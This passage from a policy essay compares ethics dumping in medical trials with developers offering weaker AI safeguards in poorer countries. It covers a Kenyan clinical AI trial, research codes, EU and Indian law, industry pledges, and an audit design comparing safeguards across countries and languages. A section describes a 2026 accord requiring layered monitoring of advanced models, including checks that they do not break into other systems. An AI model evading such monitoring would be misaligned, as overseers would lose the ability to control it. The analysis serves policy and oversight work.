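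A more important difference is how much training the people reading the advice have. Every one of these tools relies on a person to reject the model's mistakes, and these people have less training in Kano than in Nairobi, and less still in Rwandan villages. Abaluck and colleagues found that health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. In the Nairobi trial, experts judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, but thought clinicians had responded wrongly to 716, often by disregarding good advice. The rule that a clinician always decides therefore protects patients less where clinicians have less training.

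### Need, convenience and who gains

Studies have found that health workers in Kenya often miss diagnoses and prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, so the need is real. But Korom and colleagues say Penda was a good place for research because it had many patients, a wide mix of diseases, digital records and a strong quality programme. Drug companies chose trial sites for similar reasons. Penda had also built its first version of the tool a year earlier, so the project did not start with an American company looking for a country that would let it experiment.

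A convenient site, however, is a poor test of the argument from desperate need, and none of these studies compared AI with no service. Penda's patients saw a trained clinician whether or not AI was involved, and in Kano every patient saw a doctor. Even before it used language models, Penda had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year with simple software reminders and other improvements. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards, which is plausible, but staff there may also be less able to spot its mistakes.

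The results are useful to Kenyans because Penda adapted the tool to Kenyan diseases and guidelines and can keep using it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says AI is already becoming part of the standard of care there. At the trial's average of 4 cents per patient, the model would cost about $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, and patients in the AI group needed 15 cents less in antibiotics. But Penda uses the model under a commercial licence, so access depends on OpenAI's prices and on whether OpenAI continues to offer the service.

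OpenAI also gains from the study, which it presents as a template for other health organizations, and Mateen hopes to take the tool to health systems around the world. The study is much easier to defend than the plan to test Surfaxin in Latin America for the American market, because the first people to benefit from AI Consult, if it works, will be patients like those in Nairobi.

### From trials to a thousand clinics

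In January 2026, before the Nairobi trial had reported its results, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a much larger programme. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) commits $50 million in money, technology and technical help and aims to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028, which is about $50,000 per clinic. GeekWire lists the planned uses as patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. The programme starts in Rwanda and will later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*.

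allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) reports that Gates praised Rwanda's health system as one of Africa's most remarkable success stories, so anyone who wanted to avoid a capable government would probably have looked elsewhere. But OpenAI's announcement does not mention ethical review, monitoring for harm or who will pay after 2028. The programme may have these arrangements, since a launch announcement might well omit them. Without them, patients in ordinary clinics could have less protection than patients in the Nairobi trial, where researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days and reported deaths and hospital admissions to an independent board within 48 hours.

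This protection is hard to replace. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Kenyan policy researcher Liz Orembo (2026) argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, strong regulators and a press that exposes failures. A patient in Nairobi never sees AI Consult's screen, and the clinician remains responsible for the treatment. If bad advice from the model leads to the wrong prescription, the patient may never learn that AI was involved, and would have little chance of holding OpenAI to account.

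Gates answers calls for delay by arguing that introducing AI in Africa only after rich countries have benefited would widen the gap in health, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). This is a good reason not to wait for American hospitals, but Africans can also get early access through trials with strong protections, as they did in Kano. The lack of service also results partly from political choices. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the program launched about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. The Gates Foundation has since promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI in health, farming and education. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, accepts that AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut, according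 to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

### When a weaker safeguard is necessary

Local conditions can justify different advice. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* tells patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or to judge how urgently they need care. An American with a doctor nearby loses little by following this advice, but someone a day's journey from a clinic might lose a great deal. A developer could reasonably offer that person a service it would discourage in San Francisco.

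A developer that claims it cannot afford a stronger safeguard should show what the safeguard would cost. Suppose Penda wanted a doctor to check every case in which a clinical officer left a red alert unresolved. By the end of the first study, this happened in about 20 percent of visits with the tool, which would be 80,000 a year across Penda, or an average of nine an hour. If each check took three minutes, one doctor on duty day and night could handle the average load. Staffing that post would take about five full-time doctors, in a network with more than 100 clinical officers. Having a doctor examine every patient, as in Kano, might take 40. That is probably out of reach for routine care, but checking unresolved red alerts may be feasible.

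The developer should also show that the money saved by leaving out these checks reaches patients. Suppose a budget could equip 1,000 clinics without the checks or 800 with them, and each clinic sees 1,000 patients. The best estimate from the Nairobi trial, though uncertain, is that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so the programme would prevent 5,000 failures without the checks. With them, it would have to prevent more than 6.25 per 1,000 patients to do better. If a pilot showed that the checks raised the figure only to 5.5, the programme would prevent more failures without them. If they raised it to 8, leaving them out would lower the cost per clinic but prevent fewer failures overall. In either case, patients would gain nothing from the weaker safeguard if the developer kept the savings instead of equipping the other 200 clinics.

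The comparison should include simpler tools, because a clinic that cannot afford doctors may still be able to afford software reminders like Penda's. It also needs repeating as conditions change. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so a current model might prevent more failures and need fewer checks. But it would still rely on the clinician's notes. In Kano, the model's feedback improved when researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

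## What the remedies for ethics dumping achieved

A developer may have a good reason for offering poorer countries a weaker safeguard, but someone has to be able to ask for that reason and reject it if it is inadequate. Medical research has tried four ways of arranging this.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Who checks, and when | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of funding | Researchers who want the grant | The funder, mostly before the work starts | Mainly the impressions of people who review proposals |
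| Condition of market entry | Companies that want to sell in the strict market | The drug regulator, mostly after the trial | Very little |
| Law in the host country | Everyone who runs a trial there | National regulators and courts, at any stage | Trial numbers fell and later recovered; the effect on participants is less clear |
| Ethics committees and journals | Researchers who need approval or want to publish | Committees before and during the work, editors after it | Strong for the registration of trials, weaker for their conduct |

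### Conditions on research grants

After naming the problem of ethics dumping, the European Commission invited researchers to study real cases and write an "operational code of conduct", according to CORDIS, its research database. The EU-funded TRUST project, led by Doris Schroeder of the University of Central Lancashire, did both. TRUST (2018) lists more than 50 authors and acknowledges advice from five drug companies. Sex workers from Nairobi and leaders of the San, an indigenous people of southern Africa, helped draft the code. Foreign researchers had studied both groups for years.

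The result, now known as the TRUST Code, first appeared as *The Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*. It has 23 short articles, grouped under fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under Article 14, the most important for double standards, researchers should not do work in a poorer country that a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict. They may make an exception for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have, but local stakeholders must agree to it and the researchers must justify it publicly. The Code calls this "comply or explain". Other articles require research to be locally relevant, call for approval by an ethics committee in the host country even if one at home has already agreed, and give participants a way to complain. Article 23 rules out weak local data protection as an excuse for breaches of privacy.

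The Surfaxin trial would have been hard to justify under Article 14, since premature babies in the United States have the same breathing disorder. The Bangkok trial is less clear, because the cost of zidovudine might count as a local condition. The Code would have required the researchers to defend their use of a placebo in public before the trial began, though it does not settle the dispute over placebos.

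In August 2018 the Commission made the Code a mandatory reference document for Horizon 2020, then its main research fund. The fund's successor, Horizon Europe, also requires work outside the EU to comply with the host country's law and to be lawful in at least one member state, according to the Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021). This rule is easy to apply but lenient, because researchers can rely on the law of the most permissive of the 27 member states. Applicants first assess their own projects. The funder assesses a project's ethics only after accepting it, according to *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025), a University of Zurich factsheet.

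There appears to be no published study of whether the Code has changed how researchers treat people. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics Dumping*, call it a stunning success because researchers were applying it in over 40 countries. But they helped to write the Code, and their map of its use is based on where two funders' money went, so it shows reach rather than effect. Patel's *Ditch The Double Standards* reports that in 2019 Lyn Horn, head of research integrity at the University of Cape Town, the first university to adopt the Code, called its impact so far "limited" and said universities needed to monitor it.

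The best evidence comes from Andanda, in *Why values*. She too helped write the Code, but she also reviews proposals for the European Research Council. She finds that many applicants now plan properly for consulting communities and reporting back to them. But some promise to report their findings without budgeting for translation into local languages, and others cite the GDPR while ignoring the host country's own data law. Her evidence comes from proposals, however, and a good proposal can still lead to bad research. A proper evaluation could compare consent and complaints in EU-funded projects with those in other foreign projects in the same country.

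A funding condition also doesn't bind anyone who doesn't need the money. In one case that Schroeder and colleagues describe, a team from an American university began collecting blood from tens of thousands of poor Chinese villagers in 1995. An American drug company paid for part of the work and claimed the resulting patents. The villagers got a free meal and at most three dollars each. European grant rules would not have applied to either the university or the company.

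### A code written by the people studied

The San published their own rules a year before the TRUST Code. In the *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), the South African San Institute complains of researchers who avoided San leaders, photographed breastfeeding mothers at home and failed to report their findings. According to Schroeder and colleagues, researchers in one genetic study took samples from a few San individuals and published conclusions that went beyond what those people had agreed to.

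The San Code requires researchers to have the San Council's approval from the first idea through to publication. The San can refuse to work with an institution whose researchers break the rules, and in extreme cases may list offenders in a "black book". Losing the San's cooperation is a real sanction when scientists cannot get the samples or knowledge they want from anyone else.

The code has had problems in practice. The Conversation's *The San people of southern Africa*, by an ethnographer who works with San communities, reports that emails to the relevant bodies often go unanswered and that many San have never heard of the code. It is also unclear what happens to researchers who behave badly after signing. In South Africa, gatekeepers who claimed to speak for a community tried to dictate whom one researcher could interview. TRUST's *Africa* notes that the council can approve research only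 within South Africa, while the roughly 130,000 San live in five countries.

### Conditions on selling a medicine

European medicines law can cover companies that never seek a grant. It makes entry to the European market depend on what a company did elsewhere, an approach the legal scholar Joanne Scott calls territorial extension.

If an American company tests a drug in Peru, European law does not apply to the trial at that stage. If the company later applies to sell the drug in the EU, the application creates a territorial link. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) requires the company to include a statement that its trials outside the EU met the ethical requirements of EU law. The regulator then has to consider what happened in Peru, which is the second element in Scott's definition. Under a separate directive, regulators may take a foreign trial into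 account only if it followed principles equivalent to Europe's, so a company that mistreated participants in Peru could lose the evidence it needs to sell the drug in the EU.

Unlike the Brussels effect, territorial extension does not depend on what is cheapest for the company. It also differs from a law that directly governs conduct in Peru, because the company can still run a worse trial there if it gives up European sales.

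The obvious weakness, which the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on ethical and GCP aspects of clinical trials* (2012) concedes, is that a company's trials have ended by the time it applies for approval, in some cases several years earlier. The agency therefore wanted to raise ethical questions sooner, when companies ask for scientific advice or agree on plans for testing drugs in children. Its paper covers consent, compensation, placebos and access to treatment after a trial. It also lists what every host country should have, including independent, properly funded ethics committees and a regulator able to stop a trial, though the agency cannot provide these in countries such as Peru.

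Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that there is little data on the global effect of these rules. They think it is reasonable to assume that the rules gave participants extra protection, and cite 23,165 patients at 1,024 African sites in pivotal trials submitted between 2005 and 2011. The law applied to those patients' trials, but that does not show that it helped them, and few of the recorded European inspections took place in Africa.

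Seroquel is a discouraging example. Regulators approved the slow-release version in 2007, after the European rules had taken effect, despite the relapses in its placebo trial. The rules evidently did not prevent the trial, perhaps because regulators considered placebo trials of antipsychotics acceptable. Requiring trials abroad to meet home ethical standards is a weak safeguard if those standards already allow the practice that critics object to.

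EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that a new EU medicines regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and will mostly apply from December 2028. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it was to replace the 2004 regulation.

### India changes its own law

A host country can set binding rules for everyone who runs a trial on its territory, regardless of who funds the trial or where the drug will be sold. India did this in 2013, after its Supreme Court criticized the government's supervision of trials. The government told the court that 2,644 people had died during trials of 475 new drugs between 2005 and 2012, and attributed 80 of those deaths to the trials themselves. Most of the others presumably died of the illnesses that had led them to join the trials.

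That year the government required ethics committees to register, allowed inspectors to visit sites without notice, and made sponsors pay for injuries and deaths that trials caused. It also told researchers to record consent on video, a rule it narrowed in 2015 to vulnerable participants in trials of new drugs. For a death, a formula sets the compensation:

*payment = 800,000 rupees × age factor × risk factor ÷ 99.37*

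The age factor falls from 228.54 for a 16-year-old to 99.37 for someone 65 or older. The risk factor ranges from 0.5 for a person expected to die within six months to 4 for a healthy volunteer. For a death at 65, a sponsor would owe 3.2 million rupees for a healthy volunteer and 400,000 for someone who had been expected to die within six months. Income is not a factor, so the sponsor owes the same amount for a poor person as for a rich person of the same age and risk.

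A 2014 amendment made sponsors liable for injuries to patients who received a placebo in place of available standard care. This resembles London's rule against withholding attainable treatment, except that the sponsor pays for injuries afterwards instead of changing the trial.

The effect of India's 2013 rules on trial numbers is hard to separate from that of the scandals. Approvals had been falling since 2010, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. In 2019 India combined its rules into a single set and tried to win trials back, mainly by giving the regulator deadlines for its decisions. It kept compensation and added a duty to give some participants who still needed the drug a free supply after the trial. The 2019 update was at least as much an attempt to repair the damage to India's research industry as a response to the cervical screening trials, which is how Van Kolfschooten and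 colleagues present it.

A fall in the number of trials does not show that trials became safer. Even a fall in the number of deaths attributed to trials would be ambiguous, because a sponsor that must pay for such deaths has a new reason to attribute them to the disease. A fair test would have independent doctors judge whether the trial caused each injury, using cases from before and after 2013, without knowing which period each case came from.

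### Committees and editors

All three remedies rely on local ethics committees, which are often the only bodies able to judge whether a study suits the people it recruits. Schroeder and colleagues describe a problem that a committee in London would probably have missed. A Kenyan community refused to join a study because the researchers' equipment bore the medical emblem of a snake around a staff, which local people associated with the devil.

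These committees are often short of staff and money, and some foreign researchers treat them as a formality. Kenyan committee chairs reported researchers who demanded quick approval, would not give a full breakdown of their costs or insisted that approval at home was enough. In Kano, Pfizer's trial went ahead with a backdated letter from a committee that did not exist. The quality of the local review required by the TRUST Code therefore depends on the committee that carries it out, and every new code adds to that committee's work.

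Journals have a different kind of power, because academic careers depend on publication. According to TRUST, Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature* and many other journals, adopted the Code as a framework in 2022, and the publisher SAGE followed in 2023. The prospect of rejection can change how researchers conduct their studies, though a rejection cannot undo harm to participants. In 2005 leading medical journals stopped accepting trials that had not been registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

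Public trial registration is the clearest success among these remedies, partly because it is unusually easy to verify. Anyone can check in a minute whether a trial is registered, but a journal editor in London cannot easily check whether a trial participant in Mumbai understood what she was agreeing to. Companies that don't need to publish their results can also ignore journal editors' requirements.

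### Cost, paternalism and sovereignty

One objection to protecting participants is that the cost drives research away, along with the treatment they would have received. India's experience partly supports this. But India regained trials while keeping compensation, so strict protection and a large research industry can coexist, even if some sponsors never returned. Many of the TRUST Code's demands, such as translating a summary of the results, also cost little by the standards of international research. The objection is stronger when it concerns better treatment for a comparison group, which can be expensive.

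Critics also complain of paternalism. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor warn that ethical norms can flow from powerful institutions to communities that had no part in shaping them. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues accept that their own proposals could help spread "Western-style" norms. The TRUST Code partly answers this criticism because San and Kenyan authors helped write it. Its Article 8 also states that research is not a mission to impose different values, and that a study should not take place if the two sides cannot find an acceptable way of doing it.

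Article 14 still starts from the rich country's rules. A community that wants a trial those rules forbid must persuade foreign researchers to make and defend an exception. I think this burden is reasonable when the danger is a preventable infection or death, because people with few alternatives may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. It is harder to justify on matters where societies differ, such as whether families or individuals should consent.

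The sovereignty objection applies mainly to territorial extension. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite scholars who see it as unilateral imperialism because it relies on a thin connection to the EU. The EU's highest court has nevertheless upheld it for carbon emissions from international flights and for the welfare of animals during transport outside the EU. But after protests from the United States, China and India, among others, the EU soon stopped charging for emissions on most flights to and from other continents.

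Scott replies that Europeans are taking responsibility for harm they may help to cause abroad. This is persuasive for medicines, because a European patient benefits directly from the risk a Peruvian participant took. The EU also leaves Peru free to set its own rules and only declines to buy what the trial produced, much as a shop may refuse goods made by children. The reply is weaker when the link between the European buyer and the foreign harm is more distant, which matters a good deal for AI.

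### What carries over to AI

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues would apply the medicines rule to training data, making access to the European market depend on ethical data collection wherever it took place. Before a German hospital could use a diagnostic system built from Kenyan patients' files, the developer would have to show that those patients had consented. The link between the product and the patients is as close as in a drug trial, since the system is built from their data. Compliance might be harder to verify than in a trial, which has named sites and participants, because a training set may combine records from dozens of brokers. The rule would therefore have to require developers to document the origin of their data from the start.

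The same approach would be harder to justify for a finished chatbot's safeguards. The EU would be barring a developer from selling in Paris unless it also ran its self-harm filter in Nairobi, even though no European gains from the missing filter and the Nairobi version never enters the EU. Image generators are an exception, because someone in Nairobi can use one to make a fake nude image of a woman in Paris.

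Such a condition could still be powerful. In the earlier cost model, a developer gained 4.5 by switching off a cheap filter in one weakly regulated market. Suppose it also makes a profit of 50 in the strict market and would lose all of it if caught. A 9 percent chance of losing that market would cancel the gain, whereas the chance of a local fine of 10 would have to rise by 45 percentage points to do the same. But if the developer offered one unfiltered version in ten weakly regulated markets, the gain would rise to 63, and the developer would switch off the filter even if it were certain to lose the strict market. European regulators might also hesitate to ban a product over its behavior in Kenya if millions of Europeans use it.

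Compliance would be easier to check than in drug trials, since a regulator could test the chatbot itself. But the regulator would need to keep testing, because a developer can change a filter overnight.

Funding conditions are easier to apply to AI, though they cover fewer products. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest that EU-funded projects should have to follow the EU's existing voluntary guidelines on trustworthy AI when they collect data abroad. A funder could also set terms to protect a product's users. The Gates Foundation, for example, could require a complaints procedure and reporting of injuries in every clinic that Horizon 1000 equips, and a health ministry could put the same terms in a purchase contract. Ordinary ChatGPT users in Kenya would not benefit, because no grant pays for their access.

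Benefit-sharing is the proposal least suited to safeguards. It is modelled on the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement under which countries that supply plants, animals or microbes for research can ask for a share of the resulting benefits. The protocol excludes human genetic material, so health data would need a new agreement. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest that European rules on sharing health data could encourage training, technology transfer or payment for countries that provide records. They also recommend tiered consent, which lets people choose among several uses of their data. They warn that access to an algorithm is of little use to a clinic without the equipment to run it.

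These remedies make sense for data, which people can give or withhold. It would not make sense for a suicidal teenager, or a government acting for them, to give up a crisis filter in exchange for a computer in the school library. Benefit-sharing does apply to safety in one case. If Hausa speakers supply the text and judgments a company needs to build a Hausa filter, they should be among the first people it protects. Like the San, they would have some bargaining power, because the company needs something from them. Ordinary users have far less, since no council can refuse a chatbot for all Hausa speakers.

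A treaty would answer the sovereignty objection, because each country would have agreed to it. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues consider a global treaty a distant prospect, noting that the Council of Europe's AI convention, finalized in 2024, imposes few strict duties. Negotiators have found benefit-sharing especially divisive. When the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, they left the rules on sharing pathogens for a later annex.

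The most useful idea for deployed products comes from the TRUST Code rather than these proposals. Under "comply or explain", a developer would list the safeguards it provides in its best-protected market and justify each one missing elsewhere. X would have had the awkward task of explaining why it blocked the undressing of people in images only where the law required it. A company without a working Hausa filter could give an honest technical reason and a date for its next attempt. Local regulators or user groups would need a say in whether the reason was good enough, as Article 14 requires for research. Otherwise, the developer would be explaining itself mainly to people in countries that already have the safeguard.

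## Whether commitments and audits can keep AI safeguards consistent

OpenAI has come closest to making a consistency commitment, a public promise that certain safeguards hold wherever people use a developer's AI. Its February 2026 statement on localization is about governments that want ChatGPT adapted to their own languages, laws and values. Besides the red lines for every deployment, OpenAI promises that in its own consumer products, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also promises that ChatGPT will tell users when OpenAI has added information, or has removed some because the law requires it.

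OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, bars localization from overriding its more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". This restricts the changes OpenAI will make for a customer or a friendly government, but still allows changes required by local law. If a country outlawed advice on taking abortion pills, ChatGPT would tell a woman there that it had left something out, but she might still not learn when bleeding becomes dangerous.

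The promise is also weaker for people who use OpenAI's models through another organization. OpenAI encourages firms that build on its API and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT to follow the rules for consumer products, but does not require them to. The only localized product named in the February statement is a pilot for students in Estonia, which uses ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities. It is unclear whether the consumer promises cover even this pilot.

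Finally, OpenAI promises rules for how its models should behave, but not that the models will always follow them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation. The Spec also describes only the model, not monitoring and enforcement, which are separate. OpenAI has promised to disclose when an answer leaves out information, but not when a filter is missing or when it lacks reviewers who read Hausa.

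Nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for checking whether it keeps these commitments. The company has released a set of test scenarios based on the rulebook, and says it treats training that contradicts the rulebook as a serious bug. In theory, the US Federal Trade Commission could do more. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and since 2006 it has been able to seek compensation for foreign victims if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. A user in Nairobi could therefore benefit if OpenAI broke a specific promise. But the commission would have to take up the case, and a promise of "easy access" to safety information is too vague to enforce easily.

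### The Seoul and New Delhi pledges

Companies made other promises at international AI summits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, the focus of the summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi in February 2026. The companies' pledges changed in a similar way.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to decide which risks would be intolerable and not to deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below that level. The companies may consider outside evaluations, but no independent body checks whether they comply, and the text sets no penalty. By the deadline, the Paris summit in February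 2025, xAI had published only a draft.

The Seoul pledge also gives some governments privileged access to information. If companies cannot publish certain details, they should still share them with "trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The 16 companies are headquartered in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. India, ChatGPT's second-largest market, is not among them, and neither is any African or Latin American country.

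Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrate on severe risks. They base safeguards on what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, rather than where its users live. Even without these frameworks, developers have good reason to be consistent about such dangers. A terrorist in Paris could use a VPN to reach an unfiltered version meant for another country, and a virus released in Luanda could spread to California. The frameworks barely cover a suicidal user in Luanda, who poses no such threat to people elsewhere.

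The New Delhi pledge is more relevant to ordinary users because it concerns languages. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists 11 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Indian developers, but not xAI. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that they pledged to evaluate "multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They can choose which tests to use and which AI systems to evaluate.

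Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the language-testing pledge as one of two safety commitments, but a company could keep it by testing only its model's capabilities, such as whether it answers school questions in Hindi, and not its safeguards, such as whether it withholds suicide methods. The signatories also promised to publish statistics on how people use AI before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but set no such deadline for their language tests. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that the G7 started.

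In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the pledge but want companies to publish detailed results and accept tests by people they did not choose. They also warn against relying on translated tests. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indians ask.

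### How far the laws reach

Laws add penalties, though mostly for the same large-scale dangers as the Seoul pledge. China's rules are the exception.

| Law | Main dangers covered | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale risks, such as weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
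| California's frontier AI law | Catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | State officials, who receive incident reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
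| China's rules for generative AI | Illegal or harmful content, including political content | The internet regulator, before and after launch | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a detailed way to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still binds both companies. For each of their riskiest models, signatories must send the AI Office a report and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test the model.

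People outside Europe benefit from the EU AI Act only indirectly, if developers also apply its standards elsewhere (the "Brussels effect"). The Act defines the risks it covers partly by their impact on the EU market, so it would probably not cover a failure that occurred only in Swahili conversations in Nairobi.

California's definition of a catastrophe does not depend on where the victims live, but all the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident. A chatbot could mishandle thousands of separate conversations about suicide without meeting this definition. Another California law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it applies to services offered to people in California.

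The frontier law could still help people abroad if a large developer voluntarily promised in its framework to apply safeguards there. The law requires such a developer to publish a framework, comply with it and make no materially false statements about its compliance. If the framework promised that the developer's weapons filters ran in every country, and they did not, California's attorney general could sue.

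China's rules do not protect foreign users of Chinese apps, but they set unusually specific tests. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to sample at least 1,000 prompts and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of prompts that it should not answer. Because much of the testing concerns politics, a pass is weak evidence that a chatbot handles a crisis well. But other regulators could set similar pass marks for crisis responses or child safety, and require developers to meet them in each language.

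Developers write different documents for different regulators. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Signatories of the EU code may publish a shorter version of what they send the AI Office. Each law requires different information, so these differences do not mean that Californians and Europeans get different safeguards, but they do make comparison harder. An official in Kenya's health ministry who wanted to know which safeguards Kenyans receive would have to search several documents, some of them abridged, and might not find the answer.

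### The White House Accord

The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Seoul pledge but not the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. A company monitors its most advanced models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and companies face no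 penalty for ignoring it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is softer, as the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

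The four layers do not include a comparison of countries or languages. An auditor could examine only the English-language version that Americans use and still satisfy the accord. The FDA similarly inspected a larger share of drug-trial sites in the United States than abroad. Mascellino's list of dangers also omits sexual deepfakes, so SpaceX could receive a favorable report while Grok continued to edit pictures to make people appear undressed.

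Companies also have wide freedom to choose their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. If an auditor helped to design the controls, or agreed to examine only a few of them, a favorable report would be worth little. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

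A company could also use that freedom to have its auditor check its controls in other countries without waiting for a new law. The auditor will already need access to those controls, so checking whether they are switched on in Angola would add little to the cost. The minimum standards due in January could require such a check, but the published deadlines don't suggest that they will.

### An audit that compares countries

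To find out whether a developer protects people equally, an auditor would send matched requests that differ in one respect at a time. The comparison of Lisbon and Luanda suggested earlier would be a good start, and a few more would separate the effects of location, language and type of account.

| Comparison | What changes | Likely explanation for a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts in Lisbon and Luanda, in Portuguese | Location | The developer uses different settings in the two countries |
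| Free accounts in Nairobi, in English and Swahili | Language | Training or filters work less well in one language |
| Free and paid accounts in Lisbon, in Portuguese | Account type | Paying customers get a different model or filter |
| The app and the API in Luanda, in Portuguese | Product | The app has safeguards that the API lacks |

The requests should cover several dangers, including suicide, sexual images and fraud, and the auditor should report the results for each separately. Some conversations should be long, because a safeguard may fail only after many messages. For the Nairobi comparison, Swahili speakers should write half of the requests and English speakers the other half, and each half should be translated into the other language. Otherwise, the test might favor the language it was written in. The auditor should also include harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses everything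 or does not understand Swahili.

Local testers should use ordinary phones and connections. A VPN can make a tester in London appear to be in Luanda, but the developer may also use a phone number, payment card or app store to decide which rules apply. Testers should send matching requests on the same day, in random order and from new accounts, so that the effect of an update or an earlier conversation is not mistaken for a difference between countries. People who know the language should then grade the answers without being told which country each came from. In joint tests by government institutes, automatic graders missed many unsafe answers, so an audit should not rely on them alone.

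The auditor also needs the developer's configuration records, including the system prompts and filter settings for each country, the number of human reviewers for each language and a log of changes. With these, the auditor might find in a minute that a filter is off in Angola, whereas thousands of test requests could only make this likely. The auditor can also use the records to learn who made the decision and why, which helps to distinguish a deliberate cut from neglect. But identical settings do not guarantee equal protection, so the auditor needs both the records and the test results.

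### How many requests the audit needs

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2 percent of risky requests in Lisbon and 4 percent in Luanda. The number of requests needed in each city is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140*

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, which means that if the two cities were really equal, the auditor would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the auditor would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The two products in the second bracket measure how much each result varies by chance.

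The number depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| Unsafe answers in the first group | Unsafe answers in the second group | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 41% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
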